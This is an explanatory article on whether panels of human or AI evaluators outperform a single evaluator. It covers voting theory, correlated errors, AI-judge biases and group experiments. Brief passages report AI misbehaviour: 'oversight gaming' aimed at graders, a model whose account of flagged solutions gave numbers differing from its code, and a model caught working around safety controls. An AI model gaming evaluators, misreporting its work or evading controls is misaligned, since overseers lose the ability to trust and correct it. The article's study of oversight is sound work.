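# When panels of human overseers or AI judges beat a single evaluator

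## What a panel of evaluators is, and what it has to beat

A panel of evaluators is a group of two or more people or AI models that check the same AI output, together with a rule for combining their verdicts into one. An evaluator is a person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable, or which of two outputs is better. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a change to a program, or a step that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) proposes to take. Developers turn to panels because every evaluator they could use alone has known faults. Whether a panel does any better depends on which mistakes its members make and on what it is compared with, and claims about panels are often imprecise about the comparison.

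### Who checks AI outputs today

People have long set the standard, and supplying them is now an industry. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trade, describes one Mercor recruit under the pseudonym Katya. She first wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. On her next project she graded users' conversations with a chatbot on how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

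Developers use such judgments as training signals, rewarding a model for the kind of output that raters preferred. Anthropic gives crowd workers jobs that include choosing between outputs, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to the 2026 system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Outside testers also examine the models, and Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to launch.

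When the work is specialised, the evaluators are usually experts in it. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that run AI agents, 74% of those surveyed relied on people to check outputs, 52% used AI models, and 39% combined the two. In one case, an agent suggests fixes to a live computer system, and an engineer approves each one before it takes effect.

An AI judge is a language model used as an evaluator. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, treat a judge as one model plus one set of judging instructions, so the same model with new instructions is a different judge. AI judges appeal mostly because they are cheaper than people. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, paid annotators $25 an hour to compare pairs of responses and explain their choices. Each comparison took 12 minutes and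 so cost about $5. People are also slow, and they disagree with one another. For these reasons, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), AI judges are now used to rank models against each other, supply rewards in training and filter machine-written training data.

AI judges also score benchmarks. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare paperwork, GPT 5.4 grades 521 of the subtasks, nearly a third of the total. AI judges are used in safety assessment too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a judge that rates test transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated monitoring inside the company that runs whenever the model uses tools and pages a human who can stop the work.

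### The weaknesses of a single evaluator

Some of the trouble is noise. *HealthAdminBench* had two people grade each of 60 results as pass or fail, and they disagreed on four. The AI judge agreed with the human reviewers at the same rate as they agreed with each other, 93.3%. AI judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) varied the instructions given to GPT-4, and its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The instructions with the highest agreement told the model not to overthink.

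Gaps in knowledge are a different problem, because repeating the evaluation doesn't fill them. You et al. separate two kinds. The evaluator may lack a fact about the world, such as the current recommended dose of a drug, and may then mark down a correct answer only because it is unfamiliar. Or the decisive evidence may lie outside the text, as when an agent's report reads well but the agent never changed the files it was supposed to change. Taste can also mislead an evaluator. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that both people and models often prefer answers that are assertive or that fit what they already believe, even when the answers are wrong.

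AI judges have three well-documented biases of their own. Position bias is a preference for a response because of where it appears. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve judges 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, with each pair in both orders. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, picked the first response in both orders in 45.7% of cases. Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in 2.2%, so this bias has nearly disappeared in strong judges.

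Length bias has been more persistent. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. On overall quality, the gap reached nine percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Some of this gap may reflect additional content in the longer responses rather than padding.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model, is harder to measure. A model may rank its own answer first because that answer really is the best, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) controlled for answer quality. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each model ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank its own model gave it with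 the average rank the other seven gave it.

All eight AI judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the weakest model did this, though its answers mostly lost in its own rankings too. Revealing the models' names made the effect slightly smaller, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard; the judges seem to respond to something in the style. However, the comparison is only with other AI judges, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A judge that disagrees with the others about its own answer could be right, but it is harder to believe that all eight are.

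A panel helps with some of these biases more than others. A single judge can deal with position bias by reading each pair in both orders and discarding verdicts that flip. Rereading doesn't remove self-preference, and the obvious remedy is an evaluator from another model family. Most judges have a length bias in the same direction, so a vote among them will largely preserve it.

### Combining verdicts and pooling evidence

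In the simplest panel, each member judges separately, and an aggregation rule combines their verdicts into one. Verga and colleagues, who proposed replacing one large AI judge with several small ones, used two such rules. For right-or-wrong questions, they took the verdict with the most votes. For scores from 1 to 5, they took the average, since three judges often produced no clear majority. Under the stricter unanimity rule, the panel accepts an output only if every member does.

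Panel members can instead share what they know before deciding. Suppose three reviewers are checking an AI-written change to a hospital's billing program. Two have read the code and think it looks fine. The third has run it on last year's records and found that it failed for every patient who changed insurer. If they vote separately and the majority decides, they approve the change two to one. If they talk first, the third reviewer shows the others the failure and all three reject it. Talking changes the decision by giving two reviewers a fact they lacked, without making anyone more careful or skilled.

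A vote helps when members make their mistakes on different outputs, because the others can then outvote each mistake. It can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Discussion helps when members hold different evidence, provided that whoever has the decisive fact mentions it and the rest take it seriously. But it also lets a wrong member persuade the others, which can't happen when members vote separately. AI judges are well equipped to do this, because their reasons for a mistaken verdict usually support it coherently. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read the reasons judges had given for mistaken verdicts, the readers could recover the mistaken verdict from 87% of them and the correct one from only 2%.

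Many published systems mix the two designs. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes one in which a scorer proposes a grade, a critic challenges it and a third model manages the exchange, and distinguishes it from ensembles that only average several scores. You et al. similarly require the members of a checking process to perform different checks or use each other's findings. Giving several copies of a model different job titles and counting their votes does not meet their definition.

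### Three comparisons

Whether a panel "works better" depends on what it is compared with. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge the same ten outputs, and the majority decides.

| Evaluator | Outputs judged wrongly | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Carla | 3, 4, 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Majority of the three | 3, 10 | 8 of 10 |

The average-member comparison sets the panel's accuracy against the mean accuracy of its members, which is about 7.7 out of 10, so the panel wins. The best-member comparison sets it against the most accurate member, and the panel loses because Ben and Carla outvote Ana on output 3, where she was right. The same ordering occurred with real judges in *PRIMEAPE*, where a vote among the five strongest judges beat their average but fell just short of the best one.

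Beating the average member is useful if the only alternative is to pick an evaluator at random. It is of very little use if people already know which evaluator is best, but often nobody does. Mikhailov and colleagues ranked their judges separately for each combination of language and criterion, under three wordings of the instructions, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations. The best member is easy to identify once the correct answers are known, but people have to choose an evaluator before then.

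The last comparison, at equal cost, sets the panel against one evaluator with the same budget. Three reviewers cost roughly three times as much as one, and Ana might well have caught her single mistake if she had been given three times as long. With AI judges, a panel can cost less than a single evaluator. The three small models that Verga and colleagues used cost a combined $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.25 per million of output, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. A panel may therefore be the better purchase even if it performs worse than a very good evaluator.

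Instead of adding evaluators, the same resources can be used to give a single evaluator more evidence. Yu reports that, on a set of AI coding tasks, a judge that saw only the final output disagreed with the majority verdict of human evaluators 31% of the time, while a judge that could inspect each step of the work disagreed 0.3% of the time. A panel of three judges that see only the final output has to beat a single judge that can inspect each step.

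### Kinds of flaw, and how to count them

Flawed outputs escape notice in different ways. An honest mistake, such as a column of figures added up wrongly, is in plain view, and any competent evaluator who looks at the right line will find it. A panel helps mainly by making it more likely that somebody looks there.

Other flaws are merely hard to see. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a client called Anna who asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break worth up to $250,000, but it left out that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so an evaluator has to know the rule to notice the omission, and adding more evaluators who do not know it does not help.

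The hardest case is an output produced to look good to the evaluator. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was supposed to mean. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a write-up of a few days' testing that peralice calls tentative, gives a small example. An automated grader had flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating. After reading the model's own account of them, peralice at first concluded that the grader had a bug, but the account gave numbers that differed from the ones in the code. Unlike an honest mistake, an output made to look good exploits the evaluator's habits, so panel members who share those habits are likely to accept it too.

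Most flaws worth catching are also rare, so accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of an evaluator. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Counting only the cases it caught, an evaluator that accepted every output would have been more than 99.99% accurate. The problem is milder for ordinary quality judgments. In *PRIMEAPE*, a rule that ignored the responses and always gave the most common human label was right 66.0% of the time, more often than eleven of the twelve judges.

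Counting the two kinds of error separately is more informative than measuring accuracy alone. A false accept is a flawed output that the evaluator passes, and a false alarm is a sound output that it rejects. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that it rejects. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed, an evaluator that rejects 80% of the flawed outputs and 5% of the sound ones catches 80 flawed outputs, with 20 false accepts and 495 false alarms. Its accuracy is just under 95%, which is lower than the 99% of an evaluator that accepts every output and catches no flaws.

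The share of outputs that are flawed matters as well. Biskupski and Kleber deliberately built their test sets with similar numbers of flawed and sound outputs, which is a sensible way to compare judges but makes a 5% false-alarm rate look harmless. Among the 10,000 outputs above, that rate means about six in every seven rejected outputs are sound, and somebody has to read all the rejected ones to find out which. Under the unanimity rule, adding a second evaluator can raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms, but it can't lower either.

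## What voting theory predicts, and how shared errors change it

The mathematical case for consulting several evaluators dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a jury that decides by majority reaches the right verdict. His jury theorem is still the usual argument for voting panels, including panels of AI models. The theorem is correct, but real evaluators seldom meet its conditions, and some violations remove the benefit of voting entirely.

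### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that members err independently, so one member's error gives no information about the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that, under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

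Suppose three members each have an independent 70% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, with the factor of 3 because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. In general, if each member is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. With five members at 70%, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, so adding a second pair of members helps less than adding the first.

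When each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes a panel less accurate, because a majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency its members already have. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) includes this case in its statement of the theorem, with accuracy falling towards zero as the panel grows.

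### Majority vote and the unanimity rule

The theorem doesn't distinguish between accepting a flawed output and rejecting a sound one, but anyone checking AI outputs needs to. The formula above can be applied separately to the rates at which reviewers catch flawed outputs and reject sound ones. If three independent reviewers each catch 60% of flawed outputs and reject 10% of sound ones, a majority vote catches 64.8% of the flawed outputs and rejects 2.8% of the sound ones.

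Under the unanimity rule, a flawed output gets through only if all three reviewers miss it. That happens 0.4³ of the time, or 6.4%, so the panel catches 93.6% of flawed outputs. But a sound output also needs all three approvals, which it gets only 0.9³ of the time, or 72.9%, so the false-alarm rate is 27.1%. Here are the average results of each rule for 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are flawed.

| Who decides | Flawed outputs caught (of 10) | Sound outputs rejected (of 990) |
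|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.0 | 99 |
| Majority of three | 6.5 | 28 |
| Three under the unanimity rule | 9.4 | 268 |

The majority vote barely improves detection, so it would do little for a developer who set up the panel because too many flaws were getting through. Nearly all its benefit is in reducing false alarms, because voting pushes each rate away from one half, and the 10% false alarm rate is much further from one half than the 60% detection rate is.

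The unanimity rule finds the flaws, but it raises many more false alarms than majority vote. The two rules differ only on outputs that draw exactly one objection. There are about 243 of these, and about three of them, or 1.2%, are flawed. Since 1% of all outputs are flawed, a lone objection is very weak evidence of a flaw. The unanimity rule raises about 84 extra false alarms for each extra flaw it catches. That may be worthwhile for flaws that could shut down a hospital's billing, but clearly isn't for typing errors. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, the best rule depends on the decision maker's preferences as well as the advisers' abilities, and can be a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a supermajority.

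If the flaws are harder to see and each reviewer catches only 40% of them, the majority vote catches 35.2%, fewer than one reviewer working alone. The unanimity rule still catches 78.4%.

This matters for subtle flaws, which are the ones most reviewers miss. When only one reviewer in three notices that a piece of tax advice omits a deadline, a majority vote approves the advice anyway. Adding reviewers of the same kind makes this worse, since those who notice are even less likely to form a majority. A panel meant to catch subtle flaws therefore has to let a minority block an output, or at least send it for closer review, and someone has to deal with the resulting false alarms.

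### When members make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the three reviewers made the same decision on every output, both rules would give the result of a single reviewer, with 6 flaws caught and 99 sound outputs rejected. The majority vote would no longer raise fewer false alarms than a single reviewer, and the unanimity rule would no longer catch more flaws or raise more false alarms.

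Most panels' errors fall somewhere between unrelated and identical. The usual measure of overlap is the phi coefficient, φ, which is the ordinary correlation between two members' verdicts when each wrong verdict is scored 1 and each right one 0. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of three language models that issue trading signals, uses a convenient model of partly correlated votes. The probability of a correct verdict varies from item to item according to a beta distribution, and the members vote independently once that probability is fixed. The middle row below shows the model's results for the reviewers, with a correlation of 0.5 on both flawed and sound outputs.

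| Reviewers' errors | Majority: flaws caught / sound outputs rejected | Unanimity rule: flaws caught / sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 / 28 | 9.4 / 268 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 6.1 / 87 | 7.8 / 172 |
| Identical | 6.0 / 99 | 6.0 / 99 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the majority vote has lost most of its benefit, while the unanimity rule keeps about half of its extra detection. *Unanimously Bullish* proves that, under this model and when each member's accuracy p is above one half, the accuracy of a three-member majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises. On the trading signals, the majority was 59.9% accurate, compared with the 64.9% expected if the members' errors had been independent.

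### The effective number of votes

A formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish converts correlation into a number of votes. Suppose k members have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average error is a sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k², which comes to (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). For n independent members the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

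n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.25, three members are worth two independent ones, and nine are worth three. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this correlation can't be worth more than four independent members, however large it is. The limit is two at a correlation of 0.5 and about 2.6 at 0.39, the average correlation Kohli (2026) measured among nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

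Shared errors also limit what a panel can add when its members give numerical estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can contribute "tend to be remarkably low".

Shared errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each member's verdict as the result of a hidden score with two parts, one common to all members and one private. Averaging over many members cancels the private parts but not the common one. If each member is right 70% of the time and half the variation in the scores is common, the paper's formula gives an unlimited panel an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 78.4% for three independent members who are each right 70% of the time.

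The Kish number is a useful but crude warning. It comes from the variance of an average, so it fits a panel that averages scores better than one that votes. It also assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, which is doubtful when a panel contains two models from one company and one from another. The effective size also depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, computed effective sizes for one set of 32 judges on three tasks. The panel was worth about two votes when they counted right and wrong verdicts, and between 2.3 and 3.8 people when they measured how closely it reproduced the spread of human opinion. A measure of the variety in its errors gave 4.2 to 6.5.

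### What it takes to beat the best member

For three members there is no need to approximate. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, sets out an exact identity for the best-member comparison:

gain over the best member = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

B is the accuracy of the best member, D is the share of items on which both members of a pair fail, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share on which all three fail. The majority is wrong when two or three members are wrong. Adding up the three pairs' joint failures gives 3D, which counts an item once if exactly two members fail on it and three times if all three do. Subtracting 2F leaves each of these items counted once, so the majority's error rate is 3D − 2F.

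We can check this against the ten verdicts from Ana, Ben and Carla given earlier. Ana was the most accurate, at 0.9. Ana and Carla shared one error, Ben and Carla shared another, and all three were never wrong on the same item, so 3D is 0.2 and F is 0. The gain is 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1, which matches the one verdict in ten that the panel got wrong by outvoting Ana.

The next two panels show that knowing how often each pair of members errs together isn't enough to work out how often the majority errs. In both panels, three members judge 100 items, each member gets 30 wrong, and any two members are both wrong on 10.

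| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Items that all three fail | 10 | 0 |
| Items that exactly two fail | 0 | 30 |
| Items that exactly one fails | 60 | 30 |
| Majority's accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Gain over the best member | 20 points | none |

Every pairwise figure is the same in both panels. The phi coefficient is about 0.05 for each pair, and the Kish formula gives each panel about 2.7 effective votes. Yet the first panel gains 20 points from voting and the second gains nothing. In the first panel, the shared failures all fall on the same ten items, where two failures would have been enough to make the majority wrong. In the second, they are spread out, so each one makes the majority wrong on a different item.

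Under the unanimity rule, the panels' ranking reverses. Suppose all 100 items are flawed outputs and a failure means missing the flaw. The second panel catches all 100, because at least one member noticed each flaw, while the first catches 90. So it makes little sense to call one panel more diverse, and therefore better, without saying how the panels combine their members' verdicts.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that if a system always returns one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a member for each question, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − F, because it has no right answer to return when every member is wrong. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine F for three or more members. On 330 maths problems, all 67 of Chen's models failed together on 5.2%, about two and a half times the share predicted by a standard statistical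 model fitted to their pairwise correlations.

### Members of unequal ability

In Condorcet's theorem, all members are equally accurate. When accuracy differs, giving each member one vote is often the wrong rule, and the best rule can change abruptly as the members' accuracies change. Shapley and Grofman (1984) give an example with five independent members, where two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. If the best two decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree, accuracy rises to 92.7%.

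The general rule is to weight each vote by the member's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right. By Bayes' theorem, starting from even odds, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by p / (1 − p). If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, a member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets 0. Three 60% members who agree have a combined weight of 1.22, which is too little to outvote one 90% member but enough to decide between two 90% members who disagree.

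The rule sometimes gives one member enough weight to decide alone. If three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third outweighs the other two combined. Following the third member alone is right 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a simple majority. Raising the weakest member's accuracy from 55% to 65% makes a simple majority the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%. Shapley and Grofman point out that the third member's weight is the same in both cases, and only the combined weight of the other two has changed.

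All this requires knowing how accurate each member is, which is at least as hard as picking the best member in advance. Equal votes are reasonable when nobody knows which members are more accurate.

Log-odds weights also assume that members err independently. Three copies of one strong model would each receive a full weight and could outvote everyone else, even though they effectively hold a single opinion. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting members into blocs whose errors are correlated, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating each bloc as one voter. For AI judges, an obvious first guess would be to group models from the same family.

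Dependence can also help. In another of their examples, one of three members is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and each of the others is right with some fairly high probability. If that probability is 90%, a member picked at random is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 81% of the time. A majority of three independent members with the same 60% accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time. The dependent panel does better because its errors are negatively correlated, so they tend to fall on different items. Its unanimous verdicts are always wrong, however, because they include the member who is certain to be wrong.

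### Shared difficulty

Evaluators who never communicate can still make related errors, because the same causes can influence them all. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of a government in late 2007 asking a group of economists, kept strictly apart, whether a recession is coming. The economists read the same published figures and interpret them with the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong together. Even bad weather that gives them all headaches would link their errors. Secret ballots prevent members from influencing each other but don't remove these common causes.

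The least avoidable of these common causes is that some items are harder than others. Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* discusses a 1985 result by Eckhardt and Lee that independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, the core of their idea is that the probability of a randomly chosen program failing varies from input to input. Two versions can fail independently on each input and their failures can still be correlated overall, because a failure by one suggests that the input was hard.

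Each of the three reviewers still catches 60% of flawed outputs, but now half the flaws are obvious, with a 90% chance of being caught, and half are subtle, with a 30% chance. The reviewers' judgments on any given flaw are independent. A majority catches 97.2% of the obvious flaws and 21.6% of the subtle ones, or 59.4% overall. The panel is now slightly worse than one reviewer, and the earlier gain from 60% to 64.8% is gone. If p is the average success rate, φ equals the variance of the success rate across items divided by p(1 − p). Here φ is 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375, even though the reviewers have no contact and no common training.

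This result is worse than the smooth model in *Unanimously Bullish* allows, where a majority is never less accurate than its average member when p is above one half. The results differ because difficulty is distributed differently across items. In the reviewers' case, items on which most members fail are common, and few items are of middling difficulty. An average correlation can't distinguish the two situations.

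Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which enlarging a panel makes it less accurate. Half of all problems are easy, and each adviser is right on them 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each adviser is right on them 49% of the time. A single adviser is right 74% of the time overall, but the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 71% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 10,001 about 51%. This happens because the majority of a very large panel is nearly always right on the easy problems and nearly always wrong on the difficult ones.

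Reviewers who work differently can avoid some of these shared errors. Suppose one reviewer reads code and another runs it, and each misses 20% of flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of flaws. If the same half of the flaws were hard for both, and each independently missed 40% of that half and none of the rest, both would miss 8%. If the flaws that are hard to find by reading were easy to find by running the code, and vice versa, they might never miss the same flaw. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows that diverse development methods make joint failures less likely, and Littlewood, Popov and colleagues extend the argument to fault-finding in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. How well a combination of techniques works depends on how good each one is and on how far each catches the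 flaws the others miss.

It is less clear whether shared difficulty explains the correlation among AI judges. Kohli tested this with questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli then sorted the questions into three groups by how much people disagreed, and simulated independent judges with the real judges' error rates in each group. The real panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points below the simulated panel's, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that shortfall. When the questions were sorted into ten groups, it accounted for 13.5%.

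That is good evidence that the judges' shared errors don't come only from questions people find hard. However, human disagreement is only one measure of difficulty. A question can be clear to people but mislead every language model, and it would still be classed as easy in Kohli's grouping. If difficulty were measured by the share of similar models that get a question wrong, it would explain almost all the correlation, more or less by definition.

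### Can the theorem be rescued?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also by Dietrich and Spiekermann, raises a deeper objection to the theorem than the common one that voters influence each other. Holding all the common causes fixed can restore independence, but it means considering one particular problem with its particular evidence. The theorem also assumes competence, and evaluators who are right 70% of the time across all problems will be right less often on a problem where the evidence is misleading. The two assumptions are therefore almost never plausible together, since independence is plausible for problems described in full detail and competence is plausible for problems in general.

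Dietrich and Spiekermann still defend voting. The theorem they propose instead also assumes that votes are independent on each particular problem, but it requires less competence. Problems only need to be easy for members, meaning they are right more than half the time, more often than difficult. More precisely, a success rate of 60% must be at least as common as one of 40%, and the same must hold for every other pair of rates equally far above and below 50%. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the limit is 80%. Problems on which members are right exactly half the time count as half. The example with success rates of 99% and 49% doesn't meet the condition, because 49% is common and 51% never occurs.

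Adding members to a voting panel seems likely to remove accidental errors but leave those caused by misleading evidence that the members share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one possible exception, where each new member brings new evidence, as when several doctors each run their own test on a patient. Even then, something about the patient's body could distort every test. For AI outputs, the equivalent would be for each evaluator to run a new check rather than read the same transcript.

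### Applying the theory to real panels

Some of these results hold for any panel. A majority of three follows Kim's identity exactly, and no vote can find a right answer that none of its members gave. Other results hold only under certain conditions, and mathematics alone can't establish whether a particular panel meets them. Checking requires a set of outputs whose flaws are already known, and the answer may change with different outputs. If a panel was tested only on obvious flaws, its detection rate for subtle ones is unknown.

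Assuming independence gives a useful baseline even when the assumption is false. Three independent members who are each right 70% of the time on every question would disagree on 63% of questions. Much less disagreement than that is a reason to suspect shared errors, though Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, caution that easy questions and unequal members can also reduce disagreement. A unanimous verdict from the independent panel would be right 92.7% of the time. If the members' errors were identical, every verdict would be unanimous but right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees only a single unanimous verdict can't tell which panel produced it.

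The theory also can't show how often real panels gain anything. Kim tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 language models on three sets of questions, comparing the accuracy of a majority vote with that of the trio's best member. The majority vote was more accurate in 9.95% of trios on broad academic questions, 4.68% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents. Kim identified the best member after seeing the results, which is a harder standard than a developer choosing in advance would face, and the models were answering questions instead of judging outputs. Every trio had at least one member that correctly answered some question the best member got wrong, but a majority vote usually lost at least as many correct answers as it gained relative to the best member.

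## Experiments on human groups whose members hold different evidence

Voting theory describes panels that only count verdicts. Members who have seen different evidence may do better by talking first, because together they can know something that none of them knows alone. Since 1985 psychologists have tested whether groups manage to combine what they know, mostly with a task called a hidden profile. In this task, the facts that everyone holds favour a wrong choice, while the facts held by single members, once pooled, reveal the right one. Most groups choose wrongly, even when all their members want the right answer.

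### The original experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to meet in groups of four and choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory rules. The researchers had classed each fact as positive, neutral or negative based on other students' ratings. Candidate A had eight positive facts and four negative ones, while B and C had four of each.

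In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that the whole group received and two that no other member did. Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that first impressions would mislead. They gave everyone all four of A's negative facts but split the eight positive ones among the members, two each. For B, they gave everyone the four positive facts and split up the negative ones.

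| Candidate | What each member read (positive / neutral / negative) | What the group held in total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 4 / 4 | 8 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 5 / 1 | 4 / 8 / 4 |
| C | 1 / 8 / 1 | 4 / 8 / 4 |

Together, the group's members had all the information. If each had mentioned two good facts about A, everyone would have known all eight. The instructions warned members that the others might have information they lacked. Members studied the profiles, privately recorded a preference, handed the profiles back and then talked until they agreed.

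Candidate A was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but by only 18% of the 38 groups whose facts were scattered among members. In the version shown in the table, 25% of members preferred A before the discussion and 24% of groups chose A after it, so these groups did no better than their average member. Discussion also increased support for B, the wrong candidate, from 61% to 75%.

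The discussion worked much like a vote. Across the whole experiment, when at least three of the four members began with the same favourite, the group chose that candidate in 30 of 31 cases. Seven groups with scattered facts chose A, and each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

### An illustration with three reviewers

Suppose an AI agent has moved a charity's donor records to a new database, and three reviewers must decide whether to accept the work. All three have read the agent's closing report, which contains four reasons to accept: the number of records matches, a sample of records displays correctly, the tests pass, and the agent stayed within its budget. The report also contains one reason for doubt, that the agent needed three attempts at one step. The full log is long, so each reviewer reads a third of it.

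| Reviewer | What only this reviewer knows |
|---|---|
| Dana | The agent ignored a warning about date formats and skipped the recommended backup |
| Eli | The agent merged some donors with similar names and shortened a slow test |
| Farah | The agent guessed some missing postcodes and ended by checking only this year's records |

Each reviewer has the same four reasons to accept but only three of the group's seven reasons to reject. None of the seven is alarming alone, and each reviewer leans towards accepting. The seven are more worrying together, because older records may be damaged, the checks would probably have missed the damage, and there is no backup.

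All three reviewers vote to accept the work. Requiring unanimity doesn't change the result, because nobody objects. The reviewers can reach the right verdict only by telling each other what they found. But if they start the meeting by asking what everyone thinks, each hears that the other two would also accept, and a few guessed postcodes may no longer seem worth mentioning.

### How large the effect is

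Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies, with 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned far more facts known to every member than facts known to only one. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, report two correlations with decision quality from that meta-analysis, one for each measure of pooling. The correlation was 0.56 for coverage, the extent to which groups brought out their unique facts, but only 0.25 for focus, the extent to which they concentrated their discussion on those facts. It seems to matter more that each unique fact comes up than that the group discusses it at length.

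Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, had already combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups, on a wider range of tasks. Team performance had a correlation of 0.42 with sharing information of any kind and 0.50 with sharing unique information. Groups also showed a strong shared-information bias, meaning they discussed what everyone already knew more than what only one member knew. Teams shared more when their members resembled each other and when more members could have found the right answer alone, which are the situations where teams have the least to gain from sharing.

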